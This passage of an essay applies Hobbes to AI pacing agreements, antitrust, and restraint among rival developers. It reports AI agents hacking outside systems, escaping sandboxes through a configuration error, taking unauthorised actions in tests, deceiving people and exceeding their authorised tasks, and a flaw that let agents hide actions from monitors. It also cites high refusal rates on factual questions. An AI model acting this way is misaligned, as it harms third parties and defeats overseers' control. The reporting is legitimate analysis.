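- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from its makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating on such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to a letter that real text contains. Auditors would spot that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, they would have to read the company's training code and data, and it might be unclear whether an unusual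 method was cheating or just research.

Comparing companies is a smaller problem. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared set of texts for such tests.

They worry more about unused discoveries. Under a limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods that their company wasn't allowed to use fully. A company that broke the agreement could then quickly make up much of the lost progress. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow for as long as everyone kept the agreement, and there would be no enforcement to deter it.

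A limit could still be worth having. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. Ivanov doesn't assume the same is true of the leading companies, but if it is, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would give safety researchers a good deal of extra time, though it would be far from a pause. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's essay doesn't name one.

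Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to reduce to one number, which leaves more room for argument about whether a company has passed the threshold.

### Substitutes for the sword

Companies have reasons to keep promises besides fear of punishment. Hobbes's reply to the Fool relies on reputation, and Amodei says reputation has changed his competitors' behaviour. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it is plausible because researchers are scarce and can choose where to work.

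Reputation probably works best for practices that are visible and require fairly little sacrifice. It did much less to protect the promise to pause. Anthropic dropped that promise openly, and a few months later it was leading the capability rankings and selling shares to the public. Its allies didn't cast it out, although Hobbes expected allies to do that to anyone who broke faith. They may have felt that announcing a change of policy didn't cheat anyone, or they may have cared more about the models.

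Customers can reward restraint too. After Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in February 2026, its Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. But the department was also a customer, and it punished Anthropic for refusing. Customers mainly pay for what a product does for them, but the benefits of slower development go to everyone, including people who will never buy the product.

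A contract has a sword behind it because a court can enforce it. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. This shows that companies can base a contract on a vague threshold if they let a third party decide whether it has been met. But the agreement protects only OpenAI and Microsoft, and they can change its terms whenever both agree to.

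Insurers could charge careless developers more, or refuse to cover them. They have promoted safety before, notably by paying for tests of electrical equipment that might start fires. But so far they seem more inclined to stop covering AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers also price risk best when they have many past losses to study. And no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so they have little reason to spend money preventing one.

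### When the law forbids the agreement

The Sherman Act of 1890 bars American companies from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Rivals who agree to hold back better products look a lot like a cartel, and executives who join a cartel can go to prison. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust law. An American engineers' society banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would want to argue similarly that competition over capabilities is making their products dangerous. They might do better with a narrow agreement about testing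 than with a general one about speed, but they can't be sure in advance.

Judges have reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers limited a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers who agreed to a freeze would be limiting one that might endanger it. But a regulator has to be able to tell the difference, and a company that is ahead would profit from a freeze whether or not the freeze made anyone safer.

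Some options carry less antitrust risk. A company may slow down on its own, and rivals may jointly ask Congress to limit all of them. The government can also protect agreements between companies. The Defense Production Act, for example, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that officials have approved.

Hobbes would have sympathised with the antitrust authorities, since he thought private leagues among subjects were mostly unnecessary in a state and "savour of unlawful design". He argued that covenants fail in the state of nature because nobody will punish the side that breaks them. American developers face nearly the opposite problem, because the government might punish them under antitrust law for making a covenant at all. To that extent, the common power causes their failure to agree, so the failure is not evidence that such a power is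 missing.

### Who should set the pace

Some critics don't want the companies to reach an agreement among themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them if they hinder the company. The history of Anthropic's promise to pause gives some support to that prediction.

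Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff, with the same skills and a fraction of that pay, will sooner or later apply for one. If the company's backers pay the evaluators just as well, the evaluators' independence is doubtful because they rely on those backers for their income. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books.

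Hobbes anticipated this objection. He wrote that nobody who stands to gain more from one side's victory should act as arbitrator, because such a person has taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one, and "no man can be obliged to trust him". Evaluators whom a company invites in can still discover things that outsiders would miss, but they are much less useful for reassuring a rival, which needs to know that they would report a violation even if they lost their access as a result.

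Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and the November one calls for legal limits. Legislators, though, know far less about frontier models than the companies do. If Congress took its thresholds and waiting periods from Anthropic or OpenAI, the law would bind every company, but the companies would still set the pace.

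## Observed restraint and cooperation among rival developers

AI developers have sometimes shown restraint, or helped a rival, without a law or enforceable agreement requiring it. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes warns that someone who is "modest and tractable" where nobody else is will "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin.

A case of restraint counts against the comparison with a state of nature if the developer gave something up, nobody compelled it to, and rivals didn't exploit the restraint. Restraint that involves no sacrifice is compatible with any theory. If a government compelled the restraint, it is evidence of the government's power, not of trust between rivals. If rivals exploited it, the case supports Hobbes's claim that people who go first leave themselves open to exploitation.

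A case that passed all three tests would suggest that the developers are not in Hobbes's state of nature, but it wouldn't refute his account of that state. Hobbes wrote that anyone who has "sufficient security" that others will behave peacefully, and still won't do so himself, is seeking war. He would therefore expect restraint from developers who felt safe.

### OpenAI's pauses and what Anthropic did meanwhile

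In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents had also built their own message board. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, thought the agents were trying to get a high score and weren't pursuing a longer-term scheme.

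OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The main events after that were these:

- **14 August:** Anthropic says it has no need to pause if it follows the safeguards in its latest risk report.
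- **18 August:** OpenAI announces its pause.
- **Around 1 September:** Anthropic discloses that it also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One reason was that its Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions in a British government test.
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- **Later in September:** OpenAI again pauses training of its most capable models, after a research model uses a configuration error to get limited internet access.
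- **1 October:** OpenAI resumes training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the August pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI paused only part of its work, and at the rate Epoch AI has measured, the best models gain only about half a point in two weeks, which is less than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

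OpenAI's new monitoring may cost more than the pause in the long run, because it continues after the pause ends. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored model uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass this expense on to customers. If the monitors raise an alarm and staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, staff are expected to stop the work.

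No law required OpenAI to pause, but it had legal reasons to be careful. Breaking into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits and prosecution, and OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies also faced a voluntary federal review of their models.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have exploited the pause, since it was probably holding back some of its own training for part of the same period. But there is no sign that the companies arranged this. OpenAI announced its pause four days after its closest rival said it saw no need for one, so OpenAI held back without the assurance Hobbes thought people needed. This is the best evidence from that summer against the Hobbesian comparison, though the pause was short enough that OpenAI risked little.

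If the two companies had coordinated and each had been able to confirm that the other had stopped, both could have paused for longer without losing ground to each other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

The September pause is harder to judge. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was OpenAI's second in three months. Stopping work on its most capable models probably set OpenAI back somewhat, but there is no public sign that a rival sped up in response.

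OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI could have used some of the chips freed by the pause in training to serve customers, so it may have given up less by pausing then than it would have at a quieter time.

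OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood separately reported a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed this flaw too, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fix.

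### Models that companies held back

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up about a month of sales, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision, because the shelved model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, which customers would have disliked too.

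This explanation fits Claude Mythos Preview less well. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Plenty of customers would have paid for it, but Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic got a great deal of publicity, and early access may have won it some loyal customers, so the net cost is unclear.

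OpenAI's response was mixed. A week later it announced its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and also limited it to vetted users. Later that month it released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that model about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. OpenAI relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. These may have been good enough, but Anthropic's restraint kept a model this capable off the open market for only a few weeks.

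In June, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that it did so after a request from the Trump administration, and that customers needed government clearance to use the model. OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because it had just watched the government punish Anthropic.

The clearest case of a developer losing out by holding back dates from 2022. Anthropic had a working version of Claude that year but kept it for research, partly because it didn't want to speed up an AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had perhaps 100 million users two months later. Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023.

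OpenAI didn't deliberately take advantage of Anthropic's restraint, but Anthropic still lost much of the early market, as Hobbes would have predicted. But Anthropic avoided the "certain ruin" he also predicted, and four years later it had one of the two best public models.

### A delay without an accident

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

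Six weeks is a long time in this industry. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September was under a month.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was real. One said Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and moved on to later stages of training, leaving it little to delay. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced this publicly.

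Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested requiring by law. The difference fits Hobbes's view that people will do more for peace when others have to do the same.

OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits within hours of Amodei's essay, but it didn't announce a delay to match Anthropic's. It should be clearer in 2027, when both companies have released their next models, whether OpenAI exploited Anthropic's delay.

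### Help between rivals

In his reply to the Fool, Hobbes allows for some cooperation even in the state of nature, since people there need allies. But in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* he warns that people united only by a common enemy will fight each other again once that enemy is gone.

The Frontier Model Forum is something like a confederacy of AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier AI. The agreement is voluntary, but members give up little by following it. A company that warns its rivals about a new way of tricking models into helping terrorists, for example, benefits when they warn it in return. An attack on one company's model would also damage public trust in the others.

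In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese developers distilling their models. This closely resembles Hobbes's confederacy, since three rivals were cooperating against a common threat. The cooperation shows that American companies can trust each other with some sensitive information, but it does not reduce distrust between American and Chinese developers and may increase it.

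OpenAI and Anthropic took a larger risk in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models for dangerous behaviour. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published their results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, though they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's reasoning models.

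Each company had therefore voluntarily given its main competitor a chance to embarrass it. They limited the risk by testing models that were already on sale, so neither learned much about the other's unreleased work. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that August, it said it would still allow access for safety testing. The companies kept their commercial quarrel separate from their safety work, which is hard to imagine between enemies in Hobbes's state of nature.

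Researchers at rival developers also publish together. In July 2025, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the dozens of people who wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It discusses models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Some kinds of training could teach models to hide those signs, so the paper recommends that developers consider this risk before they change their training methods. The companies gave up almost nothing by writing the paper, but a developer that followed its advice might have to give up a better model.

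Disclosing security flaws is a better example of passing up an advantage. During its September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. OpenAI disclosed it, and Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions that everyone, including OpenAI's rivals, could install. A developer at war would have kept the flaw secret and used it. Still, using it would have been a crime, and someone else might have found it and attacked OpenAI. Security researchers also routinely disclose such flaws throughout the software industry.

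### Why they held back

Several motives could explain this record, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Companies hold back models that customers would dislike anyway | GPT-6.1 Astra fits, but Mythos Preview doesn't |
| Fear of liability | Companies pause after their models harm outsiders | OpenAI's August pause fits, but Anthropic's November delay doesn't |
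| Public relations | Companies choose cheap, visible kinds of restraint | Most pauses were short, but both companies paused in the summer before telling the public |
| Keeping staff | Companies pause when employees protest or leave | OpenAI had recently lost several safety leaders when it announced its August pause |
| Professional norms | Researchers cooperate even when their employers quarrel | The cross-testing in 2025 fits |
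| Law in the background | Companies hold back when officials could intervene | GPT-5.6 Sol fits |

Public relations probably mattered a lot in 2026, because both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Altman came close to saying so when he told staff that focusing on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI's effort could also be legitimate. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that it was, and that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause.

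Developers also faced possible regulation. Members of Congress were discussing an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. According to Amodei, a White House document called the Accord on Super Intelligence recommended outside evaluators for the whole industry. Companies that expect regulation may restrain themselves to delay it or to influence what it requires. If so, their restraint depends partly on a common power, even though no official has ordered it.

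Amodei offers a more hopeful explanation, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its reputation for responsibility attracts recruits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of using safety for marketing. Amodei's account partly supports this criticism, since he describes responsible behaviour as benefiting the company. That benefit makes restraint more likely to last, but also makes it weaker evidence that developers will accept a real loss.

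The companies' internal records could be used to distinguish these motives. If executives wrote before a pause that they expected to lose customers and went ahead anyway, public relations would be a less likely explanation. Logs of chip activity would show whether a company had stopped training or only moved on to its next task. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check this, if the company lets them report it.

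A company keeping up a long pause while a rival overtook it would be even better evidence of restraint, but no company has done this yet. In November, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will keep control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). If OpenAI stuck to this standard while Anthropic or a Chinese company overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence than anything that happened in 2026.

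### Restraint between governments

Governments have cooperated less than companies, and mostly on things that required them to give up little. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody could have compelled either to agree. But neither was eager to give such decisions to a machine, and the statement included no way to check compliance.

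The United States and China also both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. Their willingness to sign therefore fell as the subject came closer to their armed forces, as Hobbes would have expected of sovereigns.

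Trump has rejected international guardrails on AI. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of the technology. Britain still plans to seek a compact on AI through the G20, a group of large economies that can't bind its members without their consent.

Trump's agreement with Xi in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI incidents is more promising, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war. The agreement doesn't require either government to slow AI development, and neither is known to have slowed its companies to reassure the other.

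The hotline could still test restraint. A government that used it to report a serious accident would be admitting to its main rival that it had lost control of one of its systems, perhaps while that system was still causing damage. The rival could then use the information to help contain the accident or to take advantage of it.
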